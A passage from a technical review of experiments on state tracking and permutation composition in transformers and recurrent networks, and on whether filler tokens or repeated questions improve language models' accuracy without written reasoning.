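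Tirosh and colleagues trained one feedback model sequentially, which is slow, and it solved problems of every length in the training range. They then trained others in parallel, feeding them the output probabilities of a "teacher" model that had already processed the same sequence. One teacher was the sequentially trained feedback model, and the other was an ordinary transformer trained for eight times as many steps as its student.

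| Permutations | Ordinary transformer, 8× training | Feedback, taught by the feedback model | Feedback, taught by the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | solved | solved | solved |
| 12 | 3% | solved | 100% |
| 16 | chance | solved | about half |
| 32 | chance | 96% | fails |
| 64 | chance | 65% | fails |

In the last column, the student surprisingly solved sequences on which its teacher was at chance. The teacher's running products are right for the first six or so permutations of any sequence, so the student may have learned from those how to apply one more permutation and then kept applying it. Whatever the explanation, a model of the same depth went from failing at 12 permutations to solving them once it could feed its results back into the first layer. This is good evidence that the ordinary model had too few serial steps, though the experiment didn't test whether extra width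 would have helped instead.

### Permutations written as program code

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and ordinary text rarely labels the state after every step. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns permutation composition into logs of an interactive Python session. Some commands rearrange the values of five variables, and occasional print commands show part of the current state. The printed values work much like written reasoning steps, except that they come from the Python environment rather than the model.

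The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as they spaced the prints further apart, from one per command to one every four. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model failed as soon as some commands had no print after them.

They then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch: a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. A linear recurrent network carries a state from token to token and multiplies it by a matrix at each one. In DeltaNet, the matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where the model computes the number $\beta$ and the unit vector $k$ from the token. The allowed range of $\beta$ makes a large difference. Suppose two entries of the state, $x_1$ and $x_2$, hold the contents of two variables, and $k$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.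 The update gives

$$x_1' = x_1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\beta = 2$, the two entries swap places. With $\beta = 1$, both become their average, which erases which was which. A DeltaNet that restricts $\beta$ to values from 0 to 1 therefore can't perform a swap in this way.

The version that allows $\beta$ up to 2 tracked the state perfectly in all five training runs and kept working on longer sessions than it had trained on, with prints further apart. The transformer didn't learn the task, and the restricted DeltaNet didn't learn it reliably. In the successful model, one head in layer 12 set $\beta$ to about 2 on most tokens. Shrinking that head's $\beta$ made accuracy collapse, while doing the same to any other head in the layer changed nothing.

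Siems and colleagues caution that real code often has hidden updates, for example ones that depend on a random choice. The model then has to track probabilities over states, and they show that linear recurrent networks can do this badly.

### Shortcuts that stop at the training length

A parallel method that reaches the final state in fewer steps than there are updates is often called a shortcut. Some shortcuts are correct at every length, such as the two rounds of counting that compose permutations of three objects. Others work only up to a certain length. A model that has learned four rounds of merging can handle 16 permutations, but 17 need a fifth round that it has no layers for. Training on sequences of up to 16 permutations does not favor a method that also works on 17.

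A model may not learn a single method even for the sequence lengths it trains on. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tested models on sequences of permutations of five objects and concluded that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length. Mamba, a recurrent design, did so to a lesser extent.

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, measured how this depends on the kind of update. Their benchmark, StateBench, has four levels, all built from the same underlying sequences so that the number of variables and the positions of the updates match:

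| Level | Example of an update | Smallest class known to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | AC0 |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | AC0 |
| Change by its own value | x = x + 5 | TC0 |
| Exchange | swap x and y | NC1 |

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels well at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, versions with no position code failed immediately, while versions with the common rotary code lasted to about ten times the training length. Transformers didn't fully learn exchanges, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a variant of the network above, generalised perfectly on the first three levels. With the wider range of $\beta$, it also handled exchanges up to about ten times the training length.

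Transformers failed on long inputs even when they only had to remember a value that never changes, so a failure beyond the training length is poor evidence that a task is serial. Their failure on exchanges within the training lengths is more informative, though it could still be due to either a lack of depth or a failure to learn.

Written reasoning can also fail at lengths not seen in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), models that wrote out their steps generalised less well to length 50 on permutations of five objects than on parity or on evaluating logical formulas. A chain of thought supplies the serial steps, but the model still has to find the right item at each one, and these models often retrieved the wrong object name or marker from earlier in the text. Each step of the permutation task takes many more tokens, which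 the researchers suspect made training noisier, and they expect more training to help.

### Collecting updates at the last token

A model can sometimes track changes without updating a state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies existing language models on stories about seven boxes. Each story lists the boxes' contents, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends by asking what one box contains.

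To find out what the models stored, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. At the last token of the question, in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model apparently didn't maintain a full record of the boxes' contents as it processed the text.

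Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model works through the updates to one box in order, layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but this was not the case. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel once the question appears.

They describe this as a non-sequential strategy for a sequential task, but the task is less sequential than it looks. Every instruction names the object and its destination, so an object's location depends only on the last instruction that mentions it. This corresponds to the overwriting level of StateBench, which constant-depth circuits can solve. When instructions instead swap the contents of two boxes, no single instruction determines where an object ends up. Tang and colleagues suspect that the named objects explain why their models didn't build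 up states across layers, unlike small models that another group had fine-tuned on permutations.

The parallel method is also crude. When a story removes an object from one box, the model appears to mark the object as removed from every box. This caused no errors in the original stories because each object appeared only once. Tang and colleagues then wrote stories in which it would cause errors. In one type, the hat is in Box 3 and the story says to remove the hat from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama wrongly dropped the object in 84% of these cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. In another type, the story removes an object and then puts it into a different box. CodeLlama lost the object in 62% of these cases, but the larger model did so in only 1%. Erasing the mark restored the object in many of the failed cases, which is stronger evidence than the probes alone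 that the model uses the mark.

### Letter swaps, answered directly or written out

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models on a task where every update is an exchange. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps of box positions. The model either writes the full arrangement after every swap or gives only the final one. There are 24 arrangements, so guessing is right about 4% of the time. These are some of the results, each with 300 problems per number of swaps:

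| Model | Written out, 24 swaps | Immediate answer, 2 swaps | Immediate answer, 4 to 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 27% | 4% |

Xin also checked that the models used what they wrote. She replaced one arrangement in the middle of a model's chain with a wrong one and let the model continue. In 99.6% of cases, Qwen3 14B gave the answer that followed from the wrong arrangement.

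Permutations of four letters form a solvable group, so this task is not NC1-complete, and four swaps can be combined in only two rounds of pairwise merging. Theory therefore doesn't explain why models with dozens of layers could only guess the result of four swaps. More likely, their training never taught them to combine several swaps in one pass.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a preprint from the company Attractor Dynamics, found a similar failure on an even shorter sequence. Qwen3.8-27B had to compose two permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases and usually repeated the latest permutation. With written steps, it was right in 96. Tracking each object takes two dependent steps, so a lack of layers can't explain this failure either.

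Some evidence points the other way. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar asked models which of two people stood further right after up to 10 swaps among three people in a line. Without written steps, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 82% after one swap to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, which was not told to reason, was right at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps from 1 to 10. But it may have written some steps anyway, and there were only 50 sequences.

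### A thousand room swaps

With enough written reasoning, current models can track a state through far longer sequences. Lee gave ten models documents in which five people start in five rooms and then swap rooms in pairs, up to 1,000 times. Pairwise swaps can produce every permutation of five objects, so this is the NC1-complete task. The models could not run code or use other tools, and an answer counted as correct only if all five rooms were right.

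| Model | Correct at 1,000 swaps, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15,534 for 1,000. At 1,000 swaps, that is roughly 28 tokens per swap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, as we would expect if the models work through the swaps in order.

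Five documents are too few to pin down a success rate, since a model that succeeds only 55% of the time would get all five right about one time in twenty. One of the five also happened to end with everyone back in their starting rooms, so a model that ignored the swaps would get that one right. Still, if a single wrong step spoils the answer, even a 55% success rate requires fewer than one error in 1,600 steps.

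The models read the swaps easily, and their failures came from combining them. Lee had seven of the models list the pairs, 50 lines at a time, and an ordinary program applied the swaps. All seven then solved every document, including Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron, which had solved none of the longest documents by reasoning.

Petty and colleagues report less success on StateBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Limits on output length may explain part of this. When Lee ran Opus 5.5 on 30 problems from the third level, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and at most 16,384 tokens of output, it solved all 17 that it finished and ran out of tokens on the other 13. Having room for written steps wasn't enough for GPT-6 Sol, which finished 28 of the 30 but got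 only one right. Quadrupling its limit and raising its reasoning effort brought it to four.

### The missing test with filler tokens

None of these experiments gave the models filler tokens, and a literature search found no published test of filler on permutations of five objects. The nearest results are for chains of equations, where Brauer and colleagues measured a gain from filler.

In theory, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, filler does not help idealised transformers with logarithmic precision track a fixed number of states over arbitrarily long inputs. Petty and colleagues prove that, under this conjecture, such transformers can track exactly those finite states whose updates involve only solvable groups, and that they need no filler to do so. Filler lets them solve every problem in TC0, but under the same conjecture TC0 contains no other finite-state tasks. Filler could still help at a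 particular length, through the two-level guessing method described earlier.

For a fixed number of layers, an experimenter could first find the length at which immediate answers fail, as Tirosh and colleagues did for two layers, and then add filler after the sequence. The amount needed would grow quickly with the length:

| Permutations | Filler tokens for guessing in two levels |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100 |
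| 12 | 625 |
| 16 | 2,625 |
| 25 | 16,250 |
| 64 | 3,203,125 |

The method may need several layers, and a model with that many layers might also be able to merge without filler, so filler might help only within a narrow range of lengths.

The test would need three further conditions. Some models should get training targets at the filler tokens, such as whether the path assigned to each token agrees with the permutations, because small transformers didn't learn to use filler from answers alone on parity or 3SUM. Others should write the running product, to confirm that they can learn the single step. The same models should also learn to add rotations of a ring with 120 places. That task has as many states and as large a table as permutations of five objects, but threshold circuits can do it in constant depth. If filler helped on the ring at every length but on permutations only at short ones,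 the results would match the conjecture. If it helped on neither, the likely problem would be training.

An easier version could use existing models. Xin's prompts already cover immediate answers and written steps. An experimenter could add a condition with 50 or 500 dots before the answer, with worked examples that also contain dots. Four swaps of four letters is the natural place to start, because every capable model was guessing on that task and a parallel solution exists.

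## Arithmetic and competition mathematics without written working

Nobody seems to have tried the test with dots on permutations, but several groups have run similar tests on mathematics. They give an existing model the same questions with and without filler tokens and make it answer without written steps. In 2023 most models gained nothing from the filler. By the end of 2025 some gained several percentage points, and in 2026 a few gained more than ten. The source of these gains is less clear.

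### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps only because its extra tokens give the model more computation. They ran a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as an assistant, on eight multiple-choice tests. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. They then replaced the chain with filler tokens, each a space followed by three dots, and increased their number in steps of five from zero to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

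Most of these tests left little room for a gain, however. A chain of thought supplies as much width as the same number of dots, so dots are unlikely to add much where a chain adds little. On seven of the eight tests, the chain changed accuracy by between −5 and +4 points. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where the chain raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The model also relied on its chains there, since cutting them short changed more than 60% of its answers. The lack of a gain from dots is therefore informative only on AQuA.

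In a 2023 test on four kinds of mathematics problem, filler such as the letters of the alphabet raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by about 10 percentage points. GPT-4 showed little or no clear gain on adding a list of numbers, continuing quadratic sequences or finding greatest common divisors. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from filler.

Filler tokens ought to help most easily with finding the greatest common divisor, because the task has an obvious parallel method. Euclid's algorithm is serial. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18 and keeps the remainder, 12, then divides 18 by 12 and keeps 6, then divides 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6. The parallel method gives each whole number from 1 to 18 its own filler token, checks which of them divide both 48 and 18, and picks the largest. This takes two dependent steps regardless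 of the numbers' size, but the number of tokens grows tenfold with every extra digit. GPT-4's results on this task were noisy and showed no trend, so its gain on word problems probably didn't come from such a method. One guess is that the model does arithmetic unreliably and that extra positions let it repeat a calculation and average out the errors.

### Gains without any training on filler

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found a clearer gain in December 2025. In *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats to Improve (No-CoT) Math Performance*, he had models answer relatively easy competition problems without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right with an immediate answer and 51% with filler tokens. Repeating the problem also helped. Unlike the small transformers that Pfau and colleagues trained on 3SUM, these models had no special training with filler.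 Brauer and colleagues describe the gains that Greenblatt measured in commercial models as smooth and dependent on the length of the filler, which makes it less likely that they come from a quirk of one prompt.

Filler tokens do not help on every set of tests. In a June 2026 study of tasks that models answered without a chain of thought, adding between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens gave no overall improvement across the benchmarks. Repeating the question modestly improved some models' results.

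The evidence from small open models is also mixed. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 copies of one of six characters, such as a space, a dot or a dash, and gave the models no solved examples. The largest gain was 12.4 points, for SmolLM2, the smallest model. Larger models gained less. Beyond 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

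That gain came on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Jang and colleagues scored these by comparing the probabilities the model gave each option letter, so anything that shifts a weak model's preference among the letters can change the score, whether or not the model has computed more. Their mathematics results are weaker. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did best with 256 filler tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B got worse at first and then improved at 256. On GSM8K, Llama improved at first and then got worse. Qwen2.5 14B gained almost nothing on either set. With 500 problems, sampling error is about two points, and the best of several filler lengths will usually look better than no filler by chance. The models also had written rationales on both sets, so the results don't measure what filler adds to an immediate answer.

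Filler could help when placed just before the word "Answer:", but accuracy collapsed when the filler came just after it. A model tends to predict another space after a long row of spaces.

### A second copy of the question

Repeating the question gives more consistent gains than adding dots. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared a prompt with the same prompt written twice, using seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek that were told not to reason. The seven benchmarks included GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The study ran the multiple-choice benchmarks once with the question first and once with the options first, making 70 comparisons in total.

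Repetition was significantly better in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, so if repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 would have passed it by chance, split between gains and losses.

Causal attention, as described earlier, explains much of this, and the gains were indeed larger when the options came before the question. The effect was very large on a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show it, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right after reading the prompt once and 97% after reading it twice.

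As a control, they padded the prompt with dots to the length of the repeated version, and this did not improve accuracy. In principle, blank tokens can replace a second copy, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but the models evidently had not learned to use dots this way. However, the padded prompt included an instruction to ignore the dots as irrelevant, and the prompts shown in the paper include no solved examples with dots. The control therefore shows that length alone doesn't account for the gains from repetition, but it is weaker evidence about how well the same models could use filler under better conditions.

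Repeating the question helped little when the models reasoned in writing, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Reasoning models often begin by restating the question, which already gives them a second copy.

### The ceiling on what filler can add

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask how accurate a trained model can be without the content of its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of a given polynomial size can reach on inputs of length $n$. If somebody replaces a model's chain with filler, or with another copy of the question, the model answers in one pass over a text that a constant-depth circuit could have produced. The whole procedure is then a constant-depth circuit too, and so

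$$\text{accuracy with filler} \le \text{ceiling}.$$

The uplift (accuracy with filler minus immediate-answer accuracy) is therefore at most the ceiling minus immediate-answer accuracy. The result holds for every transformer with logarithmic precision, however it was trained.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, transformers without written working can do no better than guess on some long sequential tasks. One such task is composing long random sequences of the 60 even permutations of five objects, where guessing is right 1 time in 60. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running product, and these solved sequences of every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written products at test time, accuracy fell to the guessing rate. These models had learned to write out the products, not to compute over filler, so the experiment doesn't show how models trained with filler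 would do on permutations, and that test is still missing.

On competition mathematics the ceiling is unknown, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much filler could add. The same researchers therefore directly measured the loss from erasing the chain of thought. Open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 points on MATH-500 and AIME, a harder high-school competition. Filler gave Opus 4.5 a much smaller gain of 6 points, though the models and problems differ. The loss also overstates what written steps contribute, because models trained to reason in writing are rarely given an empty chain.

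Shuffling the sentences of a finished reasoning chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. When the model saw only the beginning of the chain, its accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A model reading a finished chain therefore needs little more than the sentence that contains the result, and sentence order matters only while the model is writing the chain.

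### Three tasks from different complexity classes

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, offer the closest thing to a test of the theory on large models. They compared three tasks, with 1,000 fixed problems each:

- multiplying two four-digit numbers;
- evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99;
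- counting how many different variables a short piece of code assigns a value to.

Multiplication is in TC0. For 23 × 47, the four products of single digits don't depend on each other. They are 8 in the hundreds column, 14 and 12 in the tens column, and 21 in the units column. The columns add up to 8, 26 and 21, and carrying gives 1,081. Threshold gates can add up each column in constant depth. They can also do the carrying in constant depth, because it amounts to adding a few long numbers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 digit products, so 16 filler tokens could hold one each. According to Baherwani and colleagues, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without reasoning, but frontier models can't solve five-digit ones without a chain of thought.

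Counting variables is in TC0 as well. A circuit can check whether each assignment's variable has appeared before and count the assignments where it hasn't. If the code sets x, then y, then x again, only the first two assignments count.

Nested expressions are different, at least as they grow. In ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) * 2, where % gives the remainder after division, the model can compute 1 + 3 = 4 and 15 % 7 = 1 at the same time, but it must finish both before subtracting to get 3, and it must subtract before doubling to get 6. With unlimited nesting, such expressions can encode any logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, *x* AND *y* is $x \cdot y$, and NOT *x* is $1 - x$. Evaluating logical formulas is NC1-complete, so evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard.

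In theory, we would therefore expect an uplift on multiplication and counting, but no lasting uplift on long nested expressions. The expressions in this test are short, though, with only five to seven operations. They take at most seven dependent steps, and only three if the nesting is as balanced as possible. A model with dozens of layers may have enough depth for that, so an uplift here would not contradict the theory.

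### Thirteen models with and without counting

In the main comparison, the prompt contained ten solved examples, then the new question, then the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler (about 200 tokens). The examples contained the same filler. The baseline prompt omitted the filler from both the examples and the question. Where possible, the researchers also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it could not start reasoning in text.

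| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no prefill) | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (no prefill) | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
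| GPT-5.5 (no prefill) | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

With 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a change of less than about 4 points could be chance. The standard error is smaller for models close to 100%, so a change of that size is less likely to be chance.

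The largest number in the table, Opus 4.6's 91.7% with filler, is also the least reliable. The companies behind the three models marked "no prefill" don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply, so these models sometimes reasoned in text despite the instruction not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded such replies, which tends to remove the harder problems. Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies when asked to produce counting tokens. Judging by the reported margins of error, its score with filler rests on roughly 80 answers, compared with about 410 for the baseline. Opus 4.5's results show how much discarding replies can matter. On nested arithmetic, it scored 67% when it generated the filler itself and the researchers discarded the 61% of replies that contained reasoning, but 57% to 58% when they prevented reasoning. The difference is about as large as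 the whole uplift from filler.

### Whether the gains follow the complexity classes

Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, appears to behave as theory predicts. With ten examples in the prompt, all 17 kinds of filler that the researchers tried helped it count variables. Some helped it multiply, but none helped it with nested arithmetic.

| Task | Class as the problem grows | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
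|---|---|---|---|
| Counting variables | TC0 | all 17 kinds of filler help | no room to improve |
| Four-digit multiplication | TC0 | depends on the kind of filler | 71.8% to 81.8% with counting |
| Nested arithmetic | at least as hard as NC1 | no kind of filler helps, from 11% | 45.8% to 57.0% with counting |

Qwen3-235B got only 11% of the nested expressions right without filler. If a model can't do the individual operations reliably, extra positions won't help, whether or not the task is serial. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the lack of uplift to this low baseline. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it solved 0.9% of the nested problems, and no filler changed this. Without solved examples, it also got 0% on multiplication, which is in TC0, and filler didn't help.

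For Opus 4.5, whose baselines left room for accuracy to rise or fall, filler helped about as much on nested arithmetic as on multiplication. Measured as the share of errors removed, the difference was a little larger, at 35% on multiplication and 21% on nested arithmetic. Theory would suggest a difference in that direction, but for Sonnet 4.5 the shares were 12% and 13%. Gemini 3 Flash improved on nested arithmetic and had almost no room to improve on multiplication.

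DeepSeek V3.2 is the best evidence for the predicted pattern. With filler, it gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, where it started at 34.5%. It is only one model, though, and Sonnet 4.5 gained 8.7 points on nested arithmetic from a lower baseline. Across the table, a model's baseline predicts its uplift better than the problem's complexity class does. The models that gained clearly on nested arithmetic all solved at least 31% of the problems without filler, and all the models below that level gained little or nothing.

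The most likely reason is that these problems are too short for the class to matter. Opus 4.5 may have enough layers for seven dependent steps but too little capacity for the work within each step. Multiplying 47 by 83 inside a nested expression takes four single-digit products, and filler can help with those as it does with four-digit multiplication.

A more direct test would hold the number of operations at seven and change only the nesting. A balanced expression has three levels, and one in which each operation uses the previous result has seven. If filler mainly adds width, the uplift should shrink as the nesting gets deeper. The difference should be easier to see with longer expressions, say of 50 operations, provided models can still solve some of them without filler.

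### Which filler, and with how many examples

The content of filler matters a lot, though it should hardly matter whether filler consists of dots, numbers or animal names if it only provides extra positions. The researchers in this study tested 17 kinds, including counting, the Fibonacci numbers, the digits of pi, random numbers, lists of animals, fruits and US states, and the repeated word "pause". For each model, they adjusted the sequences to about the same number of tokens.

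On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no solved examples helped it most when there were five or ten. Random numbers and the digits of pi, for instance, went from harmful to helpful. The average gain over all 17 kinds was small. With 100 filler tokens, it was 0.9 points with no examples (12 kinds helped and 5 hurt), 0.8 points with ten, and 0.1 points with twenty (9 helped and 8 hurt). At another filler length in the same sweep, all 17 kinds helped when the prompt had ten examples, by 2.1 points on average.

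Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to the kind of filler. With ten examples, almost every kind helped it somewhat, and none made it worse. Counting helped it most but did not help Qwen3-235B on the same multiplication problems. Random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with nested arithmetic but not with multiplication.

Filler can change how a model responds rather than how well it computes. Qwen3.5-397B had a baseline score of 90.6% on the multiplications, with ten examples on the researchers' own machines. With animals, fruits, colours or the NATO alphabet as filler, it scored close to 0% because it wrote long texts instead of short answers. A mixture with 25% animal names was enough to cause this. Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points. Its baseline on the same problems was 99.3% through an outside service, so how a provider runs a model can change its score by more than the Fibonacci filler did.

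These results help explain the null result of 2023. Lanham and colleagues used one kind of filler, and their published prompt contains no solved examples with filler. Without examples, Qwen3-235B would also have seemed unable to use random numbers or the digits of pi. The missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing did include three.

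### Filler that cannot see the question

An uplift from filler tokens would normally suggest that the model computes something about the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with 100 filler tokens. They blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, while the answer position could still attend to everything.

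Without filler or examples, the model got 57.3% right. With counting tokens as filler it got 60.9%, and it still got 60.7% when those tokens were blocked from attending to the question. A blocked token holds the same vector whatever the question is, so it can't hold a product of digits or any other partial result. The gain of about 3.5 points in this setting must therefore come from something else. The researchers suggest that the filler changes how the answer position spreads its attention, or that it helps simply by moving the answer further along in the text.

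They also blocked one source at a time. These are some of the results for multiplication, with the same model:

| Prompt and filler | What the filler could not see | No filler | Filler | Filler with the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| No examples, counting | the question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| No examples, counting | other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
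| Ten examples, random numbers | the solved examples | 64.0% | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | the question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | other filler tokens | 64.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

The first three entries in the "Filler" column come from the same condition but range from 47.2% to 50.8%. Most of the differences between blocked and unblocked filler are smaller than that 3.6-point spread, so the table doesn't show which source matters most. It also isn't clear why accuracy without filler or examples is about 42% here but 57.3% in the first experiment. Even with the block in place, though, filler improved accuracy in every row, and counting tokens improved it by at least 6 points.

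Results from Opus 4.5 suggest that filler doesn't help merely by lengthening the prompt or changing the model's state in a generally helpful way, since either effect should have made filler before the question more useful than it was. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while repeating it after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points. On nested arithmetic, the changes were −1.6 and +6.7 points. Causal attention prevents filler tokens before the question from attending to it. The comparison is imperfect because filler before the question also doesn't separate the question from the answer. Removing the instructions' hint about how to use the filler made no difference, so the model wasn't simply following advice.

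Brauer and colleagues found more direct evidence of question-specific computation in DeepSeek V3. Copying the stored values at the filler positions from one question into another pushed the model towards the answer to the first question. As with Opus 4.5, filler before the question did not help.

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) compares four places for meaningless tokens on MATH-500 and AIME: the start of the system prompt (the general instructions that come first), between the system prompt and the question, a random place, and the end of the input. Only tokens between the system prompt and the question improved accuracy. When the tokens came at the end of the input, the model repeated them and answered no questions correctly. The model processes tokens between the system prompt and the question before it reaches the question, so the gains can't come from extra computation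 on the problem. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the paper attributes the gains to shifts in the activity of the model's feed-forward networks and reproduces them by changing that activity directly, without adding tokens.

Two mechanisms therefore seem to be at work, and they need not appear in the same model. A fixed string of tokens can put a model into a state in which it answers better, and this requires no access to the question. A model can also use the positions after a question to work on it. The theorems about circuits describe only the second mechanism, and an uplift alone isn't enough to tell which of the two produced it.

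Qwen3-235B may use both, depending on the task. On counting variables, where filler helped it more reliably, the researchers trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors at the filler positions. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With animal names as filler, which helped the model a lot, a probe at layer 75 was right 70% of the time. With Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little, it was right 55% of the time, about the same as a probe on the model without filler. This suggests that the vectors contain more information about the question when the filler is better. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the transplants in DeepSeek V3.

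They then copied the vectors from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 0 closed 95% of the accuracy gap, but this is almost the same as swapping the tokens themselves. Copying at layer 60 closed only 40% of the gap, and copying at any layer from 70 onwards closed none, so the rest of the model must already have extracted any useful information from the filler by then. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers worked almost as well as animal names alone, while the reverse order was worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

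### Training a model to use filler

The small transformers on 3SUM had to learn to use dots, and Baherwani and colleagues tested whether training could also strengthen the effect in a large model, Qwen3-235B. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, did not transfer the ability in any configuration they tested.

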